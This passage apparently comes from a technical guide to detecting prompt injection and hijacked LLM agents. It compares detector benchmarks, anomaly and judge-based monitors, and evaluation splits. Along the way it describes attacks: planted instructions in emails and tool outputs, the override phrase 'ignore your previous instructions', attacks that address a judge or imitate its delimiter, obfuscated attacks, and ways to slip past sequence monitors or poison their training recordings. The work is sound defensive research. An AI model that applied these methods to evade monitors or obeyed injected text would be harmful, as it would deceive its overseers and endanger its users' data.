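| Llama judge | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard ranked first of the 15 detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it to avoid false alarms on harmless sentences with suspicious words, but it still raised false alarms on tool outputs. For example, it gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score, 1.00.

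Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For detection rates, tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. Neither value is statistically significant, but with only 15 detectors, the 0.28 could still reflect a real, moderate relationship.

False-positive rates were more consistent, with a tau of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. Rates on ordinary text did not predict rates on these benchmarks well. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's benign outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A builder can therefore learn a lot by testing candidate detectors on the agent's own benign outputs, which requires no attacks.

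The detection rates are less certain than they look. The main AgentDojo test had 585 benign outputs, so at a false-positive rate of 1% the threshold depends on about six of them. The 95% interval for the Llama judge's detection rate on AgentDojo is 27% to 75%. The setup also favours the detectors, because Liu chose each threshold on the same benign outputs used in the test and none of the attacks adapted to the detectors.

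Changing the format reduced false alarms but didn't improve detection. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard caught about as many attacks as before. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

Most detectors also missed many attacks of certain kinds. Some BIPIA attacks are instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and no other caught more than 20%. The Qwen judge caught 61% to 69% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that change how the model answers the user's question. Its instructions were worded in terms of actions and tasks, which may explain part of that gap.

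### What the training data explains

Liu looked for an explanation in the detectors' training data. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had published enough to check.

PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including complete emails, tables and programming answers. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found none of the test half in PIGuard's data. The 95.1% in the table was measured only on the test half, so PIGuard had not memorised those attacks. But it had trained on the same kinds of documents, with attacks from the same source inserted in the same ways.

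The training data also includes 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but in short prompts, typically about 180 characters long, instead of inside tool outputs. When attacks were placed in product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those with attacks it hadn't.

Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs mattered more than whether the detector had seen the attack text. Consistent with this, Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks, and its developers had trained it partly on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the five relevant datasets for exact copies of attacks and found none from BIPIA or InjecAgent and none of AgentDojo's attack templates, but the data may still contain paraphrases.

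This evidence is suggestive but limited. Only nine of the InjecAgent attacks were new to PIGuard, so one or two unusually easy ones could have hidden a real benefit from having seen attacks in training. The detectors also differ in size, age and design, not just training data. Isolating the effect of form would require training two copies of the same detector on the same attacks, one with the attacks as short prompts and the other with them inside tool outputs.

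The format of the training data can't be the whole explanation either. Sheltron was trained on agent inputs but caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo attacks, while Prismor was trained on short prompts and caught 72.2%. Liu points out that AgentDojo's attacks are blunt orders such as "ignore your previous instructions", which resemble the direct attacks in Prismor's training data. Prismor's detection rate fell to 15.2% on τ-bench, where the attacks are worded differently. A builder should therefore look for old attacks with varied wording and aims, and also put them in the right format.

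### Putting old attacks into the agent's own formats

If Liu is right about form, old attacks should be more useful for training when placed inside the new agent's tool outputs. The procedure below is an inference from Liu's results and replay method, and the study did not test it for training detectors.

1. Collect old attacks with their dates, sources and aims, and group near copies together. Set some groups aside for testing, preferably the newest, before creating any examples. Otherwise, the same attack could appear in an email during training and in a calendar entry during testing.
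2. Extract the text that the attacker wrote and adapt it to the new agent. A calendar assistant can't make a bank transfer, so an order to send money might become an order to invite an outside guest. Vary any names and addresses that recur in the old data.
3. Record the tool calls from benign sessions and run them twice in a test account, restoring the account to the same state each time. Ignore anything that differs between the two runs, such as the current time, in later comparisons.
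4. Put each attack where an outsider could really write it, such as the description of an invitation, and run the same calls again. Let the agent's own tools produce the output. Pasting the attack into a finished output would miss changes that the tools make, such as added line breaks or shortened text.
5. Compare the new outputs with the clean ones and label those that contain the attack. Check that enough of the text has survived to count, because a tool might return only the first 100 characters of a description.
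6. Repeat the process with harmless text of similar length in the same fields, including legitimate requests, and label these outputs as benign.

Suppose an old dataset contains a short prompt that tells an assistant to ignore its task and email the user's address book to a stranger. The builder rewrites it as an instruction to share the user's calendar and saves it in the description of a test invitation. The agent's calendar tool returns a JSON record that contains the instruction along with the times, guest names and identification numbers. In another copy of the record, the description contains a colleague's request to bring the budget figures. Both records have the same format, so the detector has to tell them apart by what the descriptions say.

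The method produces training data for content detectors, since it labels outputs by whether they contain an attack. It's less useful for action detectors, because a hijacked agent would depart from the recorded calls and the builder would have to run the real agent to see what it did. Running the agent also shows which old attacks still work on the current model.

One attack placed in eight fields is still one attack, so the builder should report the number of separate attack groups as well as the number of examples.

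A small experiment can show whether reformatting the old attacks is worthwhile. The builder trains one copy of a detector on the old attacks as short prompts and another on the same attacks inside the agent's tool outputs, using the same benign data for both. The builder then places the attacks set aside in the first step in real tool formats and tests both copies on them at the same low false-positive rate. Leaving a whole dataset out of training would make the test stricter. If the second copy catches no more attacks than the first, the builder would do better to look for more varied attacks than to keep reformatting the old ones.

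## Detect attacks without any attack examples

Builders can also make detectors without attack examples. An anomaly detector flags sessions that differ from an agent's ordinary ones. A prompted judge is a language model that receives the user's request and written instructions, and decides whether the agent's action, or the text the agent has read, fits them. In principle, both can catch kinds of attack nobody has thought of.

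### System calls in 1996

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues built an anomaly detector for running programs. Programs use system calls to have the operating system do things such as open a file. The researchers reasoned that a program like sendmail, which delivers email on Unix computers, makes these calls in a fairly small number of orders. An attacker who takes over the program usually needs it to do something it doesn't normally do.

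"A Sense of Self for Unix Processes" (Forrest et al., 1996) built a detector using only recordings of sendmail handling ordinary messages. The detector stored which system calls followed which within a short sliding window, ignoring arguments such as file names. To check a new run, it slid the same window along the run and counted the combinations it had not stored. Several known attacks on sendmail produced such combinations.

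Tool calls are a natural equivalent for agents, because the software that runs them can record them all.

### Three benign traces and two new ones

Suppose an email agent has six actions: List shows the emails, Read opens one, Find searches the user's files, Open opens a file, Send sends an email, and Answer reports back to the user. The builder has three benign traces:

- **Summarise my emails:** List, Read, Read, Read, Answer
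- **Send my colleague the slides she wants:** List, Read, Find, Send, Answer
- **Look up a figure in a report:** Find, Open, Answer

With a window of three actions, these traces contain seven different sequences: List-Read-Read, Read-Read-Read, Read-Read-Answer, List-Read-Find, Read-Find-Send, Find-Send-Answer and Find-Open-Answer. The anomaly score of a new trace is the share of its sequences that are not on this list.

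| New trace | Its sequences | Not on the list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked: List, Read, Read, Find, Send, Answer | List-Read-Read, Read-Read-Find, Read-Find-Send, Find-Send-Answer | Read-Read-Find | 1/4 = 25% |
| Harmless: List, Read, Translate, Answer | List-Read-Translate, Read-Translate-Answer | Both | 2/2 = 100% |

In the hijacked trace, the user wanted a summary, but the second email made the agent find the user's tax documents and send them to a stranger. In the harmless trace, the user wanted an email translated, and the agent used a new translation tool. The harmless trace scores higher, so any threshold low enough to catch the theft also flags the translation.

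The attack scores 25% only because the agent happened to open another email before the planted one. If it had opened the planted email first, the trace would have been List, Read, Find, Send, Answer. The agent produces the same sequence when it shares slides with a colleague, so the attack would have scored zero. Collecting more benign traces would make this worse, because eventually one will include reading two emails and then looking for a file, which adds Read-Read-Find to the list.

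The names of the actions don't show who received the file, which file it was, or what the user had asked for. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) recovers some of this information by recording whether each argument came from the user's prompt, a trusted source or an untrusted one. It blocks calls that don't match known legitimate sessions. The two traces would now differ if the slides went to an address in the company directory and the tax documents went to one that appeared only in a stranger's email.

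### Sommer and Paxson's objections

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors for computer networks while network operators hardly used them. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training data than at finding things that don't. A detector trained only on normal traffic has to treat anything unlike its training data as suspicious. This is safe only in a closed world, where the training data covers everything normal. Three of their objections apply directly to agents.

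The detector finds unusual events, but the operator wants to find attacks, and unusual events are often harmless, like the translation above. Research on agents also sometimes uses "anomaly" for problems other than attacks. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, builds a dataset of more than 60,000 traces and uses most of it to train a model that finds failed tasks, redundant steps and agents that carry on when they should stop. A good score on that task is only weak evidence that the model can detect hijacking.

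Errors also do more harm in security than in most uses of machine learning. A bad book recommendation does little harm, but a false alarm can take up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. This objection is weaker for agents if most false alarms lead to only one retry, as in Anthropic's system.

Finally, normal network traffic varies enormously, even from one hour to the next. How much an agent's normal behavior varies depends on its job. One that books appointments at a clinic repeats a few procedures all day, while a general assistant might edit a spreadsheet and then plan a holiday. Sommer and Paxson advised keeping a detector's scope narrow, so their argument applies most strongly to detectors for general assistants.

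### Agents that follow a procedure

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for agents with a set workflow. One of the test agents directs clinic patients to the right departments. It extracts the symptoms, looks up suitable departments and fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs two checklists, and the agent can fetch them in either order.

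TraceAegis allows for this by putting each tool one level below the tool that leads to it and treating tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then splits each trace into units. If A1 leads to A2, and A2 leads to both B and C, the trace A1-A2-B-C becomes the units A1-A2-B and A1-A2-C. A language model summarises when each unit occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

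To pass, a new trace must consist of known units and meet their conditions. If an agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the trace fails because it breaks a condition, even though the calls come in a familiar order.

The team tested the clinic agent and another that submits purchase requests. For each, they collected 1,300 benign traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half had a familiar order with the wrong content. The table compares TraceAegis, which uses the language model DeepSeek-V3, with DeepSeek-V3 judging the traces without the learned rules. The false-positive rates are estimates calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

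| | Clinic: detection rate | Clinic: false positives | Purchasing: detection rate | Purchasing: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 77.7% | 5% | 75.7% | 4% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3% | 93.3% | 7% |

When the traces were not split into units, the F1 score on the clinic traces fell from 0.965 to 0.756, partly because the summarised rules mixed up visits to different departments.

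Liu and colleagues also tested the detector on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. Testers planted instructions in a configuration file that, among other things, made the agent write its report before verifying the results. The detector caught 132 of 140 disturbances to the agent's usual path. This is good evidence that the detector works for agents with a fixed procedure, but an attacker who only wants to change a figure in the report could do so without disturbing that path.

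*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) uses a similar idea to block calls. Its system, Praetor, turns recordings of benign tool calls into a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. In the email example, an agent that has just called List and Read may call Read again or Find, but Praetor would block a Send. Praetor also checks whether a call's arguments resemble those in the recordings.

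According to *Behavioral Firewalls for AI Agents*, looking up a move takes the same time regardless of the trace's length or the number of tools the agent has. Dang tested Praetor with 1,000 data-theft attempts spliced together from benign traces. One simulated attacker knew only how such firewalls generally work, while another had some of the benign traces and tried to infer the permitted moves.

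That is the right kind of test for a sequence detector, because the tax-document theft escapes detection when it consists of familiar pieces. Such tests are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reviewed eleven evaluations of trace detectors, and only Praetor's included attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Agents with more varied tasks

A general assistant has no single workflow to learn, so a detector has to learn which actions suit which request. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network for this on 5,752 benign sequences of actions, each paired with its task. One part turns the task into 128 numbers. Another reads the actions in order and turns them into 128 numbers as well, and a third tries to reconstruct the actions from those numbers. The training minimises

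total loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The contrastive loss is small when a task's numbers are closer to its own actions' numbers than to those of other tasks' actions. The reconstruction loss is small when the sequence follows patterns the network has learned. The network can therefore flag a sensible plan for the wrong task as well as a garbled plan for the right one.

For testing, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into other benign sequences, such as closing the music app during a request about new releases. The detector's F1 scores on two datasets were 0.88 and 0.94. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 10% of the benign sequences in one dataset and 4% in the other. Standard anomaly detectors, which worked from an average of all the steps, scored between 0.53 and 0.69 because averaging hides a single bad step among many good ones.

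Advani's detector also flagged 86% of 3,802 traces from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 logs of failed agents. These sets contain no harmless traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Advani chose the threshold using sequences that GPT-5 had altered, so the method isn't quite free of attack examples.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, set the threshold from benign traces alone. Their detector draws each session as a graph, with steps as points and arrows showing which step passed data or work to which. For training, it makes altered copies of benign graphs. Some copies change only harmless details, such as the order of two independent steps. Others break one of four rules:

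- Each agent keeps to its role.
- Data come from the expected source.
- Delegated work returns to the agent that asked for it.
- Retries come to an end.

The network learns to place harmless copies near the original and rule-breaking copies far from it. Skynet then groups the benign sessions into 150 clusters. If *z* is the position of a new session and *c*₁, …, *c*₁₅₀ are the cluster centres, its anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

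*S* = min over *k* of ‖*z* − *c*ₖ‖²

When the team replaced the 150 centres with a single one, the detection rate fell by about a third. This supports Sommer and Paxson's point that normal behaviour varies, and suggests that a detector can handle some of that variation if it learns many versions of normal.

Skynet flagged 5 of 562 benign test sessions, or 0.89%. It caught all 111 abnormal traces in one benchmark, all 200 in another, and 82.7% of the 497 in a third, which covers a broader range of risks. On the third benchmark, TraceAegis caught 34.6%, with a false-positive rate of 3.4%.

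The two perfect scores warrant caution because all the benign sessions came from one collection of simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, while the abnormal ones came from separate benchmarks. Some abnormal sessions may have looked unusual because their tasks or tools were unfamiliar, as the outside addresses did in the simulated network traffic from 1999. Zhang and colleagues report that Skynet did worse on indirect prompt injection than on more overt attacks, because the hijacked sessions looked much like benign ones. They recommend adding a detector that checks content.

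The same approach works on a model's internal activations. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. In some of their models, the list had 16,384 features and about 100 were active for a typical input. They grouped about 206,000 safe examples into clusters and kept the features that were active most often. The score is the distance from a new example to the nearest cluster centre, counting only those features:

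score = sum of |*z*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ| over the kept features *j*

Here *z*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j* in the new example and *μ*ⱼ is its average in the cluster.

The task was to detect harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks in chat, so the results apply only indirectly to hijacked agents. On Llama 3 8B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.972 for a probe trained on labelled harmful examples. But at a 5% false-positive rate, it caught only 45.7% of harmful cases, while the probe caught 90.5%.

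Chen and colleagues then added harmless text from two sources absent from the training data. The AUROC fell to 0.712 on Llama 3 and to below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, on three of the other five models. These results illustrate Sommer and Paxson's third objection.

A correction brought the AUROC above 0.96 on all six models, but it used labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. A builder with no attack examples can supply only the harmless labels. For a general assistant, an anomaly detector is therefore more useful for choosing sessions to review than for blocking actions by itself.

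### Attacks hidden in the recordings

All these detectors treat their training sessions as normal, so if the recordings include an attack, the detectors learn that the attack is normal. For example, adding the hijacked email trace to the three benign ones would put Read-Read-Find on the list, and the next identical theft would score zero.

TraceAegis is especially vulnerable to this because new data can add relationships between tools but never remove them. A single bad trace could therefore permit an unsafe order of calls until someone rebuilds the model without that trace.

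Hidden attacks can also make the threshold too high. Suppose a builder assumes that 10,000 recorded sessions are all harmless and sets the threshold so that 100 of them exceed it. If 50 of the sessions contain attacks, and all 50 are among those 100, only 50 harmless sessions exceed the threshold. The threshold is then higher than the builder intended, and the detector can miss milder attacks.

Sessions without an attacker can still contain the actions an attacker would want. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* used 392 benign AgentDojo traces, and in 65 of them the user's own request was one of the benchmark's attack tasks. The agent was right to carry out these requests, but a detector that learns from the tool calls without the request would learn to treat the attacker's goal as ordinary behaviour.

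A few precautions follow from these examples, though the studies above did not test them:

- Record some sessions in test accounts that strangers can't write to. These are free of planted text but too tidy to be the only source.
- Accept a sequence as normal only if it occurs in sessions from several users. This keeps out an attack on one person, though not an email sent to the whole company, and it also excludes some rare but legitimate tasks.
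- Store a list of the sessions behind each learned rule. If one of them turns out to contain an attack, the builder can remove what the detector learned from it.
- Run a prompted judge over the recordings before training, and have a person read the sessions it flags.

### Judging an action against the request

A prompted judge needs no recordings of normal behaviour. A well-known example is AlignmentCheck, part of *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's open-source set of protections. The set also includes PromptGuard 2, which scans text for injections and jailbreaks, and CodeShield, which scans for insecure code (The Hacker News, *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework*, 2025).

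AlignmentCheck prompts a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. The prompt includes the user's request, the agent's actions so far and a few worked examples, but not the tool outputs. AlignmentCheck repeats this check after every action and flags the session if any answer is yes. The language model needs no further training.

In principle, this approach handles both of the earlier email traces correctly. The user who wanted a summary never asked for tax documents, so the judge should flag the agent's search for them before the agent sends anything. Because the other user asked for a translation, the judge has no reason to flag the new tool. In tests on AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck ranked hijacked traces well without training on them, though most of its alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

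The judge still needs to know what a request permits. A user who writes "deal with my invoices" may or may not want the agent to pay them. The attack specification can settle many such questions in advance, and a builder can turn its authority entry into rules like these:

- The user chooses who receives an email. An address that appears only in an incoming email is not a permitted recipient.
- The agent may look up the address of a person the user named, but only in the company directory.
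- The agent may follow steps in a document if the user told it to, but those steps can't add recipients or payments.
- A request for a summary permits reading and nothing else.

### AgentWatcher

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge part of the tool output as well. A long session can contain far more text than a small model can reliably check, so AgentWatcher first looks for the text that influenced the agent's latest action.

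It does this with attention weights. Let *a*ᵢ be the average attention that the model pays to token *i* of the context while processing the action. AgentWatcher scores each stretch of ten tokens by

*S*(*i*) = (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *a*ᵢ₊₉) / 10

The method takes the highest-scoring stretch of text and keeps 150 tokens before it and 50 after it, so that the excerpt is less likely to cut off the beginning or end of an injected instruction. It repeats this until it has three separate excerpts, totaling at most 630 tokens. If the attention weights of the agent's model aren't available, an open model can supply them instead.

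The judge then receives the excerpts, a short summary of the user's task, the agent's action and a list of rules. Ten rules describe injections, such as text that asks for secrets or for something beyond the task. Further rules, specific to agents, describe exceptions, such as an instruction that the agent must follow to complete the task. The judge gives a brief reason, answers yes or no, and copies out any injection it found. It is supposed to answer yes to any attempted injection, even if the agent ignored it.

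| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, standard attack | 22% | 1% |
| AgentDojo, attack that names the tools to call | 22% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attack | 24% | 4% |
| WASP, a benchmark of web agents | 31% | 2% |

With no attack present, the agent completed 71% of its AgentDojo tasks with AgentWatcher and 73% without it. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the harmless instructions in those tasks can be hard to tell from malicious ones.

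The team trained the judge on 20,000 cases, half of them with generated injections, so the results involved some attack examples. They report that the untrained judge already did well on most datasets. Selecting excerpts made little difference on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded equally rarely when the judge read everything. It helped more on some long documents. In one set of programming tasks, it cut the success rate of a direct attack from 10% to 3%.

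Each check takes about 8.2 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for Trajectory Guard. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest checking only risky actions, such as running a shell command or opening stored passwords.

One of their rules also contains an exception that can become a loophole. It treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named, so if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email don't count as an injection. But asking the agent to read Alice's email doesn't give Alice permission to take the user's tax documents, and somebody else may have broken into her account. If the user asks for a summary of all unread emails, the judge might even decide that a stranger's email comes from a named source. A safer rule would limit the exception to decisions the user has left to that source.

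### When a judge reads the attacker's text

A judge that reads tool output can mistake injected text for instructions, just like the agent it protects. An attacker can address the judge directly in an email and claim that the user approved the transfer yesterday. The attacker can also imitate the marker that ends the untrusted text and add a false rule after it. In the email contest, some teams got past a judge of this kind.

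The attacks behind the figures in the AgentWatcher table were designed to hijack agents and made no attempt to fool this judge, so the figures don't measure how well it resists attacks that do. Wang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks separately.

Hiding the tool output from the judge helps but doesn't completely isolate the judge from the attacker's text. If the agent copies part of a planted email into a message, that text reaches the judge as an argument of the tool call. AlignmentCheck can also inspect the agent's reasoning, where a hijacked agent may repeat the attacker's excuse in its own words. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary from its action detector's input for this reason.

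*Sapien* (2026) goes further by having the language model write a policy before the agent reads anything from outside. The model writes the policy for a single task, using the user's request and the tools' documentation. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the policy. If it denies a call, the agent is notified and can try something else without interrupting the user. For the request to summarise emails, the policy might allow List and Read but not Send, and nothing in an email could change the policy.

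| System | What the language model reads | How attacker text can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWatcher | Task summary, action, excerpts of tool output | Directly, in the excerpts |
| AlignmentCheck | Request, actions, possibly the agent's reasoning | In copied arguments or reasoning |
| Sapien | Request and tool documentation | Only if an attacker can alter one of these |

The drawback of this isolation is that the policy has to be written before the task's needs are fully known. If a user asks the agent to set up a project by following a file, the permitted commands depend on the contents of a file that nobody has opened yet. A policy written in advance would either allow too much or block legitimate steps. A judge that sees only the agent's actions has a similar problem, because it can't check whether a command came from that file.

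One compromise is to give the judge facts about the tool output instead of the output itself. Agent-Sentry's records of where each argument came from could supply these facts. They could show whether a recipient's address appears in the company directory or only in an email from outside, without exposing the judge to any sentence the attacker wrote. Ordinary software would have to establish these facts, since the attacker's email could also mislead a language model that reads it to extract them.

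## Test the detector on attacks it has not seen

Builders can test a detector on synthetic attacks, simulated adversaries, old attack data and recordings of normal behaviour, but real attackers will also use methods that appear in none of these. A useful test leaves some kinds of attack out of the training data and measures how well the detector catches them.

A random split puts variants of the same attack in both the training and test sets, as it did with malware families, so it doesn't test the detector on unseen attacks. If a generator has written 500 versions of a fake system notice and the builder trains on a random 90% of the examples, the training set will include about 450 of them.

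A detector's accuracy can fall sharply on types of attack that were left out of its training data. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated 5,441 prompts in 16 categories and used them to train a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model that several published detectors also use. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random split, but about 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training, accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66% that a rule labeling every prompt malicious would have scored.

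Stricter splits hold out a whole group of related examples. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| What the builder holds out | Example | What the detector can no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every session about booking a meeting | Which tools and arguments go with which task |
| Attack types | Every attack written in code | The usual form of that type of attack |
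| Datasets | Everything from the email contest | The habits of whoever collected the data |
| Tools | Every session that uses the calendar | Familiar tool names and output formats |
| A whole benchmark | All of AgentDojo | Any of the above |

The order is only a guide, because the damage depends on what the held-out examples still share with the training data. If the examples have dates, the builder can also train on older ones and test on newer ones, as malware researchers do.

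### Unseen tasks and attack types

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested a detector called MCPShield on recorded agent sessions from 80 tasks. The attacks altered the arguments sent to the agent's tools, the tools' responses, or both. One version of the detector used only metadata, such as tool names and the length of each response. Another used numerical summaries of the meaning of the arguments and responses.

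| AUROC | Random split | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Each task uses its own set of tools, so the metadata version could learn which tasks had mostly attacked sessions, but this didn't help on new tasks. The content version's score fell less, but it may still be too high. One model produced all the attacked sessions, while eight models produced the benign ones, so the detector may partly recognise that one model's writing.

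Holding out tasks is a much weaker test when the tools stay the same. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi and colleagues held out 35 tasks from AgentDrift, the collection of synthetic traces, and found no clear change in AUROC. AgentDrift tasks in the same field, such as banking, share one set of tools, so the detectors' training data already included every tool in the test.

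Attack types can also differ greatly in how hard they are to recognise without training. Akhi withheld three types from training: obfuscation, in which the attacker encodes the instruction or disguises its spelling; payload splitting, in which the attacker divides the instruction into pieces for the model to join; and attacks in other languages. In repeated runs, the classifier caught 88.1% of the split attacks but only 18.2% of the obfuscated ones. There were only eight attacks in other languages, too few to say much. The classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on.

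Training on more prompts of the old types didn't help; the classifier did about as well with a quarter of them as with all of them. But adding 24 obfuscated and split attacks raised accuracy on the rest of those attacks and the benign prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%.

Akhi also wrote new prompts in unfamiliar encodings, half of them harmless. Training on the 24 extra examples raised the share of malicious encoded prompts the classifier caught from 23.3% to 96.0%, but it also raised the share of harmless ones it flagged from 8.0% to 90.7%. The added attacks had no harmless counterparts in the training data, so the classifier learned to treat encoded text as an attack.

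Whether an attack type is new to a detector depends on the detector's training data. ProtectAI's second detector caught all 300 obfuscated attacks, probably because its training data covered similar ones. Someone who doesn't know what a detector was trained on can't tell whether a test on a given attack type measures generalisation or memory.

Leaving a type of attack out of training sometimes barely reduces a detector's ability to catch it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its developer's instructions. It held out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector still caught 99.98% on average with no false alarms. But all four families pursue the same goal, so the detector may have learned most of what it needed from the other three. The benign prompts in training and testing also came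 from one pool, which would help a detector that had only learned to recognize prompts from that pool.

### Unseen datasets

Builders often combine public datasets to get more variety. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total, to train activation probes that separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The malicious prompts included injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests.

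Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled examples into five random parts and tests on each part in turn. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then merged two nearly identical datasets and held out one dataset at a time, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones, so a probe could label the prompts in those 11 correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. A classifier trained to identify each prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

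To see which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin trained a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder and compared each feature's weight before and after removing a dataset. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* with all the data and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

*r*ⱼ = min over *i* of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 with all the data, but only 0.1 when the email contest is left out. Its retention is at most 0.125, so most of its weight came from that one dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma 3 27B. The share rises from 14% to 56% as the cutoff moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

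Some shortcuts are hard to spot because they look like real signs of an attack. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones, but lost most of their weight when a particular dataset was missing.

Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap, including giving small datasets more weight and training the probe so that a second classifier couldn't identify which dataset a prompt came from. Their overall effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. One remedy, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets, raised accuracy on the email contest by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks.

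Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting all 14 on Llama barely changed the AUROC, because other features made up for them. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes. Part of the drop in AUROC may come from differences in how those probes scale their scores.

The results for individual datasets are at least as useful as the total. When each dataset was held out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks but only 71.4% of those from the email contest. A probe on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 2B, caught none of InjecAgent's attacks. Holding out every dataset in an attack category was a slightly harder test overall than holding out one dataset, but it made little difference for indirect injections.

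Published detectors can fail just as badly when the data changes, and can do so with high confidence. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three detectors on ordinary direct prompts, then kept it fixed on other kinds of data. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed a 1% or lower probability of being attacks. Sending only inputs with middling scores to a human reviewer therefore wouldn't catch such misses.

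### Unseen tools

A new agent often has tools that appear in no training data. Abbasi and colleagues measure this with tool coverage:

tool coverage = test calls to tools that appear in the benign training traces / all test calls

If a test contains 200 tool calls and 50 of them use a calendar tool that is new to the detector, coverage is 150/200, or 75%.

The team trained several detectors on AgentDrift and then hid a growing share of the tool names in the test traces, leaving everything else unchanged. One detector used ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of the tool outputs. Another also used the number of times the agent called each tool. A third was a small neural network that took the tool names in order, along with the ten features, as input. The team set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data.

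| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positives, all known | False positives, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The detectors' ranking reversed completely somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so the detector that originally ranked first is already a poor choice when about half of an agent's tools are new.

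The reversal came from inputs that were absent from the training data. When a trace contains only unfamiliar tools, every tool count is zero, and for one detector those zeros multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. The neural network had a special code for unknown tools, but that code never appeared in the training traces, so the network had not learned how to process it.

The team addressed this by replacing a random fifth of the tool names in the training data with the code for an unknown tool. With every tool hidden, the neural network's AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794. Its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and its AUROC with all tools known did not fall.

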